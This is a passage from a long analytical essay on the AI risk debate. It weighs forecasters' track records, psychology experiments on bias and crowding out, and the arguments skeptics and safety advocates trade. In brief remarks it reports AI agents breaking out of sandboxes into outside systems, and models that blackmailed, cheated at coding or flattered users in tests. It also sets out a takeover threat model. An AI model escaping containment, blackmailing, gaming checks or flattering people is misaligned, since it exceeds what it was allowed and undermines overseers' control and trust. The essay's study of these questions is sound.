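- In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he described a few programmers who find some deep insights and build an AI in a basement. The AI then rewrites itself and soon becomes enormously powerful. Pressed on how big the jump could be, he thought the economy might plausibly grow by a factor of 10 to the power of 20 in little more than a week.

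The first two predictions failed. The third remains open because a sudden jump could still happen, but AI has so far developed differently. Progress has required huge amounts of data and computing power, and Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating both. It has also come from large companies whose products millions of people were using long before any takeover.

Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. One commenter under the post pointed out that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote the earliest predictions, and that he tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Yudkowsky also described the 2001 forecast as "only a guess" when he made it. Another commenter replied that disavowing a bad prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record. Garfinkel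 considers the nanotechnology example especially relevant because it resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI.

Another commenter argued that anyone who proposes original ideas will have a mixed record, while cautious people have few misses because they make few big claims. The commenter thought Yudkowsky deserved a lot of credit for seeing early that AI risk was worth studying, and that readers could adjust for his overconfidence. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. He later conceded that his post had not adequately supported its main conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky.

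Garfinkel's distinction seems right, and it applies equally to LeCun. His early work on neural networks is a good reason to take his ideas for new AI systems seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept his estimate that the danger is close to zero.

### Forecasts that came too early and too late

Some forecasts of very fast progress can now be checked too. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) recounts that in March 2025 Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, AI wasn't close to that across the industry. His forecast was too early but not foolish, since as of late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

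Elon Musk expected AGI by 2025, according to Marcus. That year Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, promised a "digital labor revolution" from AI agents. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describes one of these agents spending fourteen minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu. Marcus's prediction that agents would be unreliable in 2025 was good, at least outside programming.

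Forecasters have underestimated AI progress just as often as they have overestimated it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI systems did it in July 2025. Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts, who were also more worried about extinction, came closer. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

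People who follow AI full time have also underestimated its progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses forecasts its writer published in January 2026. One forecast was for the length of software task, measured by the time a person would need, that AI could complete half the time. By early March it already looked too low. The writer had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and thought by summer that this prediction had probably failed too, though the case turned out to be ambiguous.

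In the predictions that failed, forecasters were too optimistic about how soon AI would do ordinary office work and too pessimistic about problems where a computer can check the answer. Someone who made both mistakes could look like a gullible enthusiast or a stubborn skeptic, depending on which mistake was counted.

### Skeptics who accept rapid progress

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) build a position around this difference. They sort opinions by whether a person takes seriously AI's power to transform society and whether that person takes seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives take the power seriously but not the obstacles. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, since they think keeping people safe depends mainly on slowing improvements in AI. Defenders of existing institutions take the obstacles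 seriously but not the power. Kapoor and his colleagues take both seriously, and they are starting a research organization because they think too few people do.

They give the example of medicine, where AI might invent drugs very quickly but clinical trials would still delay cures by years. They think most people end the argument there, without asking the useful question of whether trials could safely become faster.

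Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* already counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so "normal" never meant unimportant, and the year's proofs didn't force them to retreat. They now say explicitly that they expect AI to keep improving quickly. The Riemann proof therefore weakens their view much less than it weakens LeCun's or Marcus's.

They have also chosen a test they could fail. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended tasks, and they plan to keep testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first round, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers start accepting such papers, that will remove one of the main reasons to doubt that AI will soon automate its own development.

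The obstacles Kapoor and his colleagues describe mostly slow down *useful* AI, which is a weakness in their argument. A hospital has to approve a new drug before its patients can benefit, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing anyone's approval there. Kapoor and his colleagues partly answer this by calling for more resilience, meaning a society that can withstand attacks and accidents, which they call the most neglected defense against AI risks. Whether resilience would be enough depends on how large the accidents can get, and the slow spread of ordinary products is little evidence of that.

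### From capabilities to catastrophe

A catastrophe of the kind safety advocates fear requires at least three things: very capable AI, an AI whose goals conflict with ours, and a failure to stop it in time. Capability forecasts concern only the first, so they are not predictions of catastrophe.

Suppose three people estimate the probability of each of these steps, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and each person multiplies their own estimates. They then learn that very capable AI has arrived, so their estimate for the first step becomes 100%.

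| | Very capable AI | Conflicting goals | Nobody stops it | Catastrophe, before the news | Catastrophe, after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocate | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Skeptic who trusts engineers | 50% | 2% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Scaling skeptic | 5% | 40% | 50% | 1% | 20% |

The safety advocate and the first skeptic made the same capability forecast, so its outcome doesn't favor either of them. The advocate's estimate of the risk is still fifty times the skeptic's. The scaling skeptic has to revise their estimate a lot, because doubt about the first step was their only reason for calm. LeCun combines the two skeptics' positions. He says AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, which is less reassuring after the past year, but he also says that engineers can make it safe, and the proofs have no bearing on that claim.

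Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast is more relevant to his present views than a correct guess about a benchmark would be, because it was also a forecast of catastrophe. Still, one failed forecast made at age 20 is weak evidence. People who predict extinction can accumulate false alarms, but no one would survive to confirm a correct prediction. The most useful predictions are therefore about events that would come before any extinction and on which the two sides disagree.

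| Question | Skeptics | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Will methods that work on checkable problems also work in open-ended research? | Marcus doubts it | Many expect it, at least for research on AI itself |
| Will agents stop breaking out once companies build better sandboxes? | LeCun calls the incidents "totally preventable" | Many expect more capable agents to find new ways out |
| Will AI improve gradually, without a sudden jump in power? | LeCun says yes | Yudkowsky has long expected a jump |

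The Riemann proof has sharpened the first disagreement. Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which can't yet make a weapon but suggests that the process might. He adds that people had long named this problem as the warning sign. That would count in their favor, but judging it fairly would require knowing who said it, when, and what they predicted would follow. Marcus concludes from the same dependence on testing that the methods will not spread far.

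The second question would be easy to turn into a bet. LeCun could name a standard for sandboxes and predict that no agent in a sandbox that meets it will reach an outside system before 2029. Safety advocates could predict at least one escape and say beforehand how much less they would worry if there were none.

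## Experiments on crowding out and on one-sided standards

Psychologists can test two claims in the dispute over AI risk without waiting to see what AI does, because both are about how people react to what they read. One, made by AI ethics critics, is that talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms. The other is that people on both sides judge experts and studies more strictly when they dislike the conclusion.

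### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

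Participants then rated existential and immediate risks. The first experiment asked whether AI was capable of causing them. The second asked separately how likely they were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The third, with 4,800 Americans, repeated all three questions. The extinction headlines had these effects:

| What participants rated | First result | Result in the third experiment |
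|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only three of the eight results remained clearly significant, and all three are increases (both results in the top row and the +0.18). Reading about extinction made people more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms too.

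The second experiment's −0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment didn't replicate it, and the third's published figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes so large a fall unlikely. The third experiment also deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, while participants in the second rated only one, picked at random.

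The ratings don't capture competition for space, though. A participant can give extinction and biased software nine out of ten each, but a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to leave something else off. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the extinction group can't show what happens when one story replaces another. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of coverage. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that talking about distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. This is more cautious than the article's title and fits the evidence better.

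Extinction may also hold the public's attention less well than other subjects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. But they wrote this ten months before Coxon's resignation, which led dozens of members of Congress to call for action.

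### Research money and legislators' time

The critics' argument is mainly about institutions, which have fixed budgets and crowded schedules. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the argument about individuals, but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which no survey of newspaper readers could settle.

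The publicity around the pause letter and the extinction statement in spring 2023 offers a rough natural test. If concern about extinction crowds out other concerns, concern about present harms should have fallen in the following months.

Warnings about existential risk from AI mostly didn't crowd out concern about its present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In 2021 the Ford Foundation promised $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023 it promised the group $1.33 million over three years. Its support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Google search data from 2022 and 2023 are less clear. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about AI and copyright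 fell by about 0.3, those about the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3, and those about most related topics barely changed.

The British government's AI summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four discussions of risk covered topics related to existential risk, while democracy, human rights and fairness shared the fourth. The organizers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That may be true, but organizers could give the same explanation if existential risk were crowding out present harms.

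This evidence is weak, both for and against crowding out. ChatGPT had just increased interest in AI, so present harms could have gained attention while still getting less than they would have without the talk of extinction. The Ford Foundation might also have given more without it, and a few months is too short for most foundations to change their plans. The figures end in 2023, so they can't show whether the much larger sums given to AI safety since then have displaced anything.

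A fall in attention to present harms wouldn't prove the critics right either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides their argument into causal steps. One version holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment made people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money distracts people from present harms. The paper gives more credence to another version, in which technology executives resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves. That could well draw attention from present harms, though the executives might do it even if nobody talked about existential risk.

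An experiment could test the claim about crowding out more directly by making people choose between priorities. Researchers could have a random half of a group of grant reviewers read a briefing on extinction risk, then ask every reviewer to divide a fixed sum among AI projects. The effect on legislators' time is harder to test, because researchers couldn't control which members of Congress heard warnings about extinction in 2023.

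### The same evidence with a different conclusion

In the classic experiment on selective standards, from 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 48 people with strong views on capital punishment realistic but invented studies of whether it deters murder. Some results suggested that it does, and others that it makes murder more common. People on both sides rated a study as better research when its result supported their view, even though the methods were the same whichever result was given.

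The effect was very large. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) puts it at r = 0.64, where 0 means the result made no difference to the ratings and 1 is the maximum. But the experiment had only 48 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The experiment's other famous finding, that mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart, has held up less well. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found that people judged essays on controversial issues in a biased way. Participants reported that their views on capital punishment had moved apart, especially if those views were extreme to begin with. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a later article in Psychological Science, found that people do move from a moderate view to an extreme one, but infrequently. It distinguishes this change from forming a moderate view after having none.

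Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman (2011) ran a similar experiment on how people judge experts, which is closer to the dispute over AI. They described a scientist with impressive credentials and changed only the scientist's conclusion about a risk. They compared "hierarchical individualists", who favor traditional authority and free markets, with "egalitarian communitarians", who favor equality and collective responsibility. The Journalist's Resource reports that 88% of the egalitarians accepted a scientist who thought global warming was a high risk as a "trustworthy and knowledgeable expert", and 86% of the individualists accepted one who thought it was a low risk. When the scientist warned about concealed handguns, 80% of the egalitarians but only 23% of the individualists accepted the scientist as an expert. Ditto and colleagues calculate an effect size of r = 0.34, from 1,466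 participants.

Someone who judges credentials this way can sincerely believe that most experts agree with them, because they don't count those who disagree as experts. But the effect has limits. Kahan's theory predicts that telling people about a scientific consensus will divide them further, but van der Linden (2017) argues in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* that it has mostly failed to do so. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, participants judged 60 claims after reading invented social media posts about them. Nearly everyone became more inclined to believe a claim when all the posters agreed with it, though some shifted much more than others.

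So a clear consensus can overcome some of the bias, but there isn't one on AI risk. About half of AI authors give at least a 10% chance of something like extinction and the other half give less, so readers can easily find distinguished experts on their own side.

### Whether one side is more biased

Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a website how well "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats and Republicans each rated the other side as much more biased. To find out who was right, the researchers combined the results of 51 experiments involving 18,815 American participants, in which liberals and conservatives judged almost identical information that either suited their politics or didn't.

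| Group | Average bias (r) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.245 | 0.208 to 0.280 |
| Liberals | 0.235 | 0.192 to 0.276 |
| Conservatives | 0.255 | 0.205 to 0.304 |

The two groups were about equally biased. Bias accounted for about 6% of the variation in people's ratings (the square of r), compared with 41% in the original 1979 experiment. The 6% figure may be too high, because the unpublished studies found only about half as much bias as the published ones.

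Liberals and conservatives can be equally biased on average but differ widely on particular subjects. In one sample of 156 people judging evidence on gun control, liberals favored the evidence that suited them (0.27), but conservatives favored the evidence that didn't (−0.25). A study of capital punishment with 47 people found the reverse (0.53 for conservatives and −0.31 for liberals). Samples this small produce some odd results by chance, but Ditto and colleagues also expect the true difference between the two sides to vary from study to study.

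None of the 51 experiments concerned AI, and views on AI risk don't follow party lines very closely, since both Trump and Harris voters favored a pause in the September 2026 poll. So it is only a guess, though a reasonable first one, that AI risk skeptics and safety advocates are also about equally biased.

In *False Equivalence*, Jonathan Baron and John Jost object to the meta-analysis. They argue that researchers had chosen topics and methods for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between left and right, and that other research suggests liberals have better habits of thought. Ditto (2019) answers in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that the experiments covered many of the most divisive issues in American politics, and that most of their designers had no interest in comparing the two sides. The mostly liberal researchers might just as easily have picked topics that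 make conservatives look bad. This objection is hard to settle because nobody has a list of all political issues to draw a fair sample from.

### When distrust is reasonable

Baron and Jost's other objection, which matters more for AI, is that the bias in these experiments is not irrational, because people should judge new information partly by what they already know. A physicist who reads that someone has built a perpetual motion machine is right to suspect the experiment.

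An invented example shows how much disagreement this defense can explain. Suppose a safety advocate is 90% sure that an AI system is dangerous, and learns the result of a study of it but not the method. Half of such studies are good and reach the right answer 80% of the time. The other half are bad and are right half the time. If the study finds danger, the advocate should think there is a 60% chance that it is a good one. If it finds no danger, the chance should be 34%. A skeptic who is 90% sure that the system is safe should reverse these two figures. The two would disagree about which studies are good, even though they follow the same rule and neither is being unfair.

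But the rule also requires the advocate's confidence to fall after the unwelcome study, from 90% to about 83%. Someone who rates the study as weaker and stays at 90% is protecting their opinion. Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, argues more generally that prior opinions may play some role, so the question is whether they play too large a role or the wrong kind.

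Ditto takes a stricter view. He argues that prior beliefs may affect what a person concludes, but that people should judge a study's quality on independent grounds, because otherwise no evidence could ever correct a mistaken belief. His argument goes too far when the method is hidden, as in the example. It is much more convincing when people can read the method, as they could in 1979, because the result then reveals less about the quality of the work. His team had also left out experiments that measured only people's general attitudes afterward, where the defense based on prior beliefs is strongest.

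People seem to change their beliefs in response to unwelcome facts, but not enough. *Learning Together Slowly* (Hill, 2017) compared how much people changed their beliefs about political facts with how much Bayes' theorem required. On average, they moved about 73% as far as they should have. When the information agreed with what they already believed, their learning was statistically indistinguishable from the ideal, so most of the shortfall came from information that conflicted with their beliefs.

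The swap test would be easy to turn into an experiment on AI risk. Researchers could show skeptics and safety advocates the same description of a computer scientist, with the same employer and prizes, and change only whether the scientist expects a catastrophe. They should also ask participants to estimate the danger before and after reading it. Without those estimates, they couldn't distinguish bias from reasonable distrust.

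### Learning who pays

Both sides work hard to expose each other's funders, presumably to change minds. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* gives some reason to doubt that this works. Participants read a scientist's claim and a critic's disagreement with it, and the experimenters varied whether the critic had relevant expertise or a vested interest.

Participants believed the claim slightly less when the critic was an expert (an average of 5.94) than when the critic wasn't (6.24), a gap of 0.14 standard deviations. The critic's vested interest had no significant effect on belief, and participants' scientific literacy didn't significantly change either result.

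If people react the same way in debates about AI, learning that an accelerationist invests in AI companies or that a safety researcher depends on a Coefficient Giving grant may do little to reduce the effect of their criticism. That would be partly bad, because funding is sometimes informative, as it was in the studies of bisphenol A. But the experiment concerned a critic's interests and didn't vary who had paid for the original finding. It also can't show whether people are one-sided about money, because that would require revealing the same funder behind a welcome conclusion and an unwelcome one.

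### Overconfidence as a sign of a crank

Crank-detection assumes that people who reject established science show recognizable signs, such as overconfidence. Nick Light and colleagues (2022) compared people's attitudes on eight scientific issues with how much they thought they knew and actually knew. According to Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*, the people furthest from the consensus generally rated their own knowledge highest but knew the least. This was true of vaccination, genetically modified food, nuclear power, homeopathic medicine and COVID-19.

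It was not true of climate change, evolution or the Big Bang. Light suggests that political and religious identity may explain the exceptions, since people who know where their group stands may not think much about how much they know themselves. *Due deference to denialism* goes further and argues that political allegiance predicts which side people take in such debates, while knowledge and rationality do not. Scientifically literate climate skeptics, for example, are quite good at identifying what climate scientists believe, so a test for cranks that looks for ignorance would miss them.

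Confidence by itself is an even less reliable sign. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, found that people with strongly positive attitudes to science were confident in their understanding, as were people with strongly negative ones. Light's dissenters stood out for the gap between their confidence and their knowledge, which an outsider can't see without testing them.

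The two sides of the AI risk debate would first have to agree on the test. Field's survey asked about instrumental convergence, an idea that safety advocates developed. A skeptic might prefer to ask how engineers train a language model, or why AI agents fail at office work. The safest test would include both kinds of question, with each side writing half.

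## The same arguments in the hands of each side

Until researchers run experiments like these on AI risk, the nearest substitute is to compare what the two sides have written about each other. Six arguments keep coming up. Five are accusations that opponents lack credentials, take money for their opinions, behave like a cult, hold a theory that nothing could refute, or ignore the experts. The sixth is that people laughed at earlier warnings that turned out to be right. Both sides have used most of these in some form, so each argument can be given the swap test, which checks whether the person making it would still accept it if the sides were exchanged.

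### Amateurs and experts

In 2015 the blogger Topher Hallquist accused LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded, of being "against scientific rationality" and having "crackpot tendencies". Alexander replied in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, where he counted four complaints about Yudkowsky, none of them about AI: that he was too sure of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, too scornful of philosophers, too confident in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them) and too trusting of Gary Taubes on diet.

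Most of this was about credentials. Hallquist thought that people usually have to become experts before they can make progress on hard questions, and that anyone who claims to have single-handedly put philosophy on a solid footing "deserves a fair dose of skepticism".

Alexander answered by applying the same rule to Hallquist, who had once written that at about age twelve he instantly saw the flaw in a famous argument for God by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Hallquist had also dismissed Thomas Aquinas's arguments for God as plain bad, and given up on a philosophy professor's defense of them after twenty pages. Alexander said that condemning Yudkowsky for the same confidence came close to "an isolated demand for rigor", meaning a strict standard that a person applies only to opponents. He made a similar point about cryonics, which Hallquist had signed up for himself and which Yudkowsky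 wasn't sure would work. Yudkowsky gave the basic technology an 80% to 90% chance, but thought humanity might well not last long enough to use it.

Up to this point, Alexander had made the stronger case. But when he turned to diet, he told Hallquist, "you are an amateur with no medical knowledge". Alexander is a psychiatrist, and he quoted leading nutrition scientists who agreed with some of the claims that Hallquist had ridiculed. The same objection applied to Yudkowsky, though, who was also an amateur when he wrote that dietary scientists had killed millions of people. He had relied on Taubes, and Alexander considered about half of Taubes's claims wrong.

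Alexander answered that Yudkowsky had brought him his ideas about diet and listened when Alexander said they were wrong, whereas Hallquist had consulted nobody. That answer relies on a different and better rule, which allows amateurs to have opinions as long as they get someone who knows the subject to check them. Hallquist had asked for nearly the same thing when he wrote that even top experts are fallible and need other experts to check their work. Since the two agreed on how amateurs should behave, their dispute was over whether Yudkowsky had behaved that way.

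Some skeptics still use the cruder rule. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country where drones keep hitting airliners. The country ignores its aviation safety experts and instead pays recent graduates and "oddball drone bloggers" to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and attack people with drones. The essay says the United States is handling AI in almost exactly this way.

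The rule against unqualified people would also exclude Andreessen and Sacks, neither of whom is an AI researcher. Greenwood could accept that, since the essay also attacks AI companies, so the rule isn't a double standard. But the comparison with aviation has a problem, because aviation experts learned from decades of flights and crashes, and nobody has comparable experience with machines smarter than people. Those who come closest include Hinton and Bengio, who are AI researchers, not oddball bloggers.

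### Coxon's resignation

The charge of ignorance became harder to make on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He said the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. He also said researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and he thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

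Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), wrote the next day that Coxon was correct. He has put the chance that everyone dies within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

A week later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) looked into Coxon's past in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He calls Coxon "the real thing technically" and says he would probably hire him if he weren't a "doomer". Goertzel objects that the public heard about a programmer who became frightened by his own work, when Coxon had worried about AI long before he worked on it.

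Goertzel alleges that Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at a London college that had reportedly taken effective altruist money, and that he received a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He suspects that Coxon then timed his resignation with the movement's help. Some of this is weakly supported, and Goertzel himself describes the exact size of the scholarship as "online gossip". He also grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

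The accusation relies on a reasonable rule, that someone who believed in a danger before taking a job is a poor example of how the job changes minds. The rule would apply equally to a lifelong skeptic who joined an AI company and later reported that everything was fine. But it concerns only whether the job changed someone's mind, so it gives no reason to doubt what either person says about conditions inside the company, or to doubt Hubinger's admission about the missing plan.

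Safety advocates have used the same kind of fact for the opposite purpose. Alexander, defending the heads of AI companies, treated their early belief in the danger as evidence of sincerity. In Coxon's case, Goertzel treated an early belief as evidence of a campaign. Each man noticed only the implication that helped him, but a person who has long held a belief is both more likely to be sincere and less informative as a convert.

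Between 2015 and 2026, attacks on safety advocates shifted from their expertise toward their connections. Hallquist accused a self-taught writer of knowing too little. By the time of Coxon's resignation, those giving warnings included staff who had built the systems, and their critics talked much more about their connections. The change is partly to the advocates' credit, since it suggests that they have become harder to dismiss as ignorant, but it also reflects their gains in money and connections.

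### People who take money for their opinions

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers", and that readers should treat their statements with that in mind. Johnston replied to the same charge in 2026 that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". Both men are right that the other side is well funded, and funding is a fair reason for some doubt.

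People who use this argument seldom apply it both ways. If taking money for a view makes a person less credible, giving up money for it should make them more credible. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, reports that Coxon gave up his shares by leaving two months before they would have vested. Goertzel mentions the shares when he retells the popular story, but gives them no weight in his own version. Safety advocates should give Timnit Gebru the same credit for losing her job at Google, whatever they think of her views on extinction.

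Andreessen explains why some people warn about AI while building it by borrowing a remark the mathematician John von Neumann made about Robert Oppenheimer: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." In his account, paid researchers give warnings for the salary, and inventors give them to look important. Someone who reasons this way can't learn anything from who is giving a warning, because they can find a discreditable motive for any speaker. A safety advocate would make the same mistake by calling skeptics with investors corrupt and skeptics without them fame-seekers.

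The charge is also easy to make carelessly. When Andreessen mentions people whom universities pay to attack AI, he links to a Stanford report. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay line by line, followed the link. He found that researchers already employed at Stanford had started a project on AI's possible benefits and dangers, and had reported many benefits and some causes for concern.

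On the other side, Johnston did more work than most people do before accusing others of running a campaign. He used AI tools to sort the critics' posts into nine lines of attack, including the "doomer cult" charge and the claim that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. But he also says that some hostile tabloid articles looked as if they might have been planted. Goertzel's suspicion about the timing of Coxon's resignation is of the same sort, and both need the same evidence to be believed.

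### Cults and strange behavior

Andreessen also said that AI risk had "developed into a cult". In an essay from autumn 2026, Duncan describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly five hundred people from the rationalist community listened to a choir of twenty-eight as the chandeliers went dark one by one. The organizer told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Duncan argues that the public can't judge warnings about AI without understanding the subculture that many of those warnings come from.

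Gyges (2026) makes the charge in its crudest form in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, and aims it mainly at Yudkowsky. The essay also contains much more serious claims about how members of that subculture have treated each other. These are allegations about people's private lives. Their role in the dispute is rhetorical, because even if accurate, they would not be evidence about what advanced AI will do. Gyges quotes a well-known OpenAI employee who repeats the insult about Yudkowsky but also calls him "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and takes what he says quite seriously.

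Safety advocates seldom call skeptics a cult. The closest parallel is probably Alexander's milder suggestion that Hallquist's background in New Atheism had misled him into attacking a movement by finding its "holy book and prophet" and proving them fallible. This too explains an argument by its author's past associations. But Alexander also gave a good example of why attacking a movement this way fails. Isaac Newton believed that the dimensions of Solomon's Temple held the key to the universe, and this is no objection to his theory of gravity.

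If readers distrusted warnings because they came from a strange, closely knit social scene, they would have to distrust more people than the essayists seem to want. Greenwood says that employees of the AI companies go to the same parties as the safety researchers. Gyges credits Yudkowsky with introducing DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel and with influencing the founding of OpenAI. If they are right, the companies' assurances that their products are safe come from the same scene as the warnings. Duncan also connects the scene to a blogger who wanted to abolish democracy and whose ideas, he says, reached the vice president's office, which is part of an administration that treats effective altruism as an enemy. The rule would therefore discredit the safety field, the AI companies and the White House, so it wouldn't help readers choose between them.

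Duncan's question about who checks the checkers is a good one when limited to evaluators' personal ties. People who evaluate an AI company may go easy on it if they live with its employees, date them or depend on them for friends, just as they might if they owned its shares. The remedy is to disclose such ties and include some evaluators from outside that social circle. An evaluator who spends weekends with accelerationist investors should disclose that too.

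### Theories that nothing could refute

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a more substantial case against Yudkowsky. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, which argues that present training methods will give AI systems alien goals. Their objection has three parts:

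1. The book relies on parables where it should give evidence. An online appendix does list real incidents, such as models that resorted to blackmail in a test, cheated at coding or flattered their users. But blackmail, cheating and flattery are human faults, so they fit "human drives" better than alien ones.
2. When AI systems behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares call this weak evidence, because companies trained the systems to seem friendly. By that reasoning a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.
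3. A theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, and none that anyone can test on earlier ones, is "functionally unfalsifiable".

The second point is strong, although companies do train their models to seem friendly, so good behavior can't prove much.

Barnett and colleagues' first point has trouble meeting the standard they set for Yudkowsky. People have lied, stolen, tortured and killed, so almost anything terrible an AI system did would count as evidence of human drives. Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, at which engineers will notice problems and fix them, so any incident short of a catastrophe can count as a problem noticed in time. Their view may be correct, but to meet their own standard they would need to describe a behavior they would call alien, or say how many failed repairs would make them worry.

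One reader defended the book by saying that "Logical chains and structural arguments are still valid epistemic tools". They are, and a sound argument shouldn't be rejected for lack of an experiment. But the same defense applies equally to Andreessen's claim that AI can't want to kill anyone, because it isn't alive. That claim is also a chain of reasoning with no data behind it. A safety advocate who accepts the reader's defense has to show where Andreessen's logic goes wrong, and can't dismiss his claim because he ran no tests.

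Some safety advocates have a better answer, that a theory can be refuted only in comparison with a rival. Suppose two people expect AI to become very capable and stay mostly obedient for five years, and disagree only about the sixth. Nothing that happens in the first five years can show that one is right and the other wrong, so neither should criticize the other's view as unfalsifiable.

That is true, but it lets very confident people off too easily. Someone who says that an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth next year ought to be able to say where in the sky to look for it. Near-certainty usually comes from detailed understanding, which should produce some unusual predictions along the way. Someone who gives a 5% chance because they find the arguments on both sides plausible has claimed much less and has less to explain. By this standard, Yudkowsky, who is nearly sure of disaster,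 and LeCun, who is nearly sure that there won't be one, have the most to explain.

### Whose experts count

The argument from expert opinion has changed the most over time. In the 2010s skeptics used it against safety advocates. Commenting on Hanson's *Contrarian Excuses*, one reader complained that most computer scientists and AI researchers rejected the warnings about AI or found them exaggerated, and that the support came from philosophers and other outsiders. Another thought outsiders needed to know only that the arguments had many steps and that opinion in every relevant field was divided.

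Safety advocates replied that these were the wrong experts. In 2014 one of them admitted to disagreeing somewhat with the leading AI authors in a survey, but said that such people usually knew a lot about current methods and had thought little about long-term effects. To the advocate's credit, they also doubted specialists in AI risk, who knew the arguments well but had no special record of predicting anything. The advocate had also written a sentence about the selection problem among scholars of religion, and it read just as well when a reader replaced "God" with "dangerous AI".

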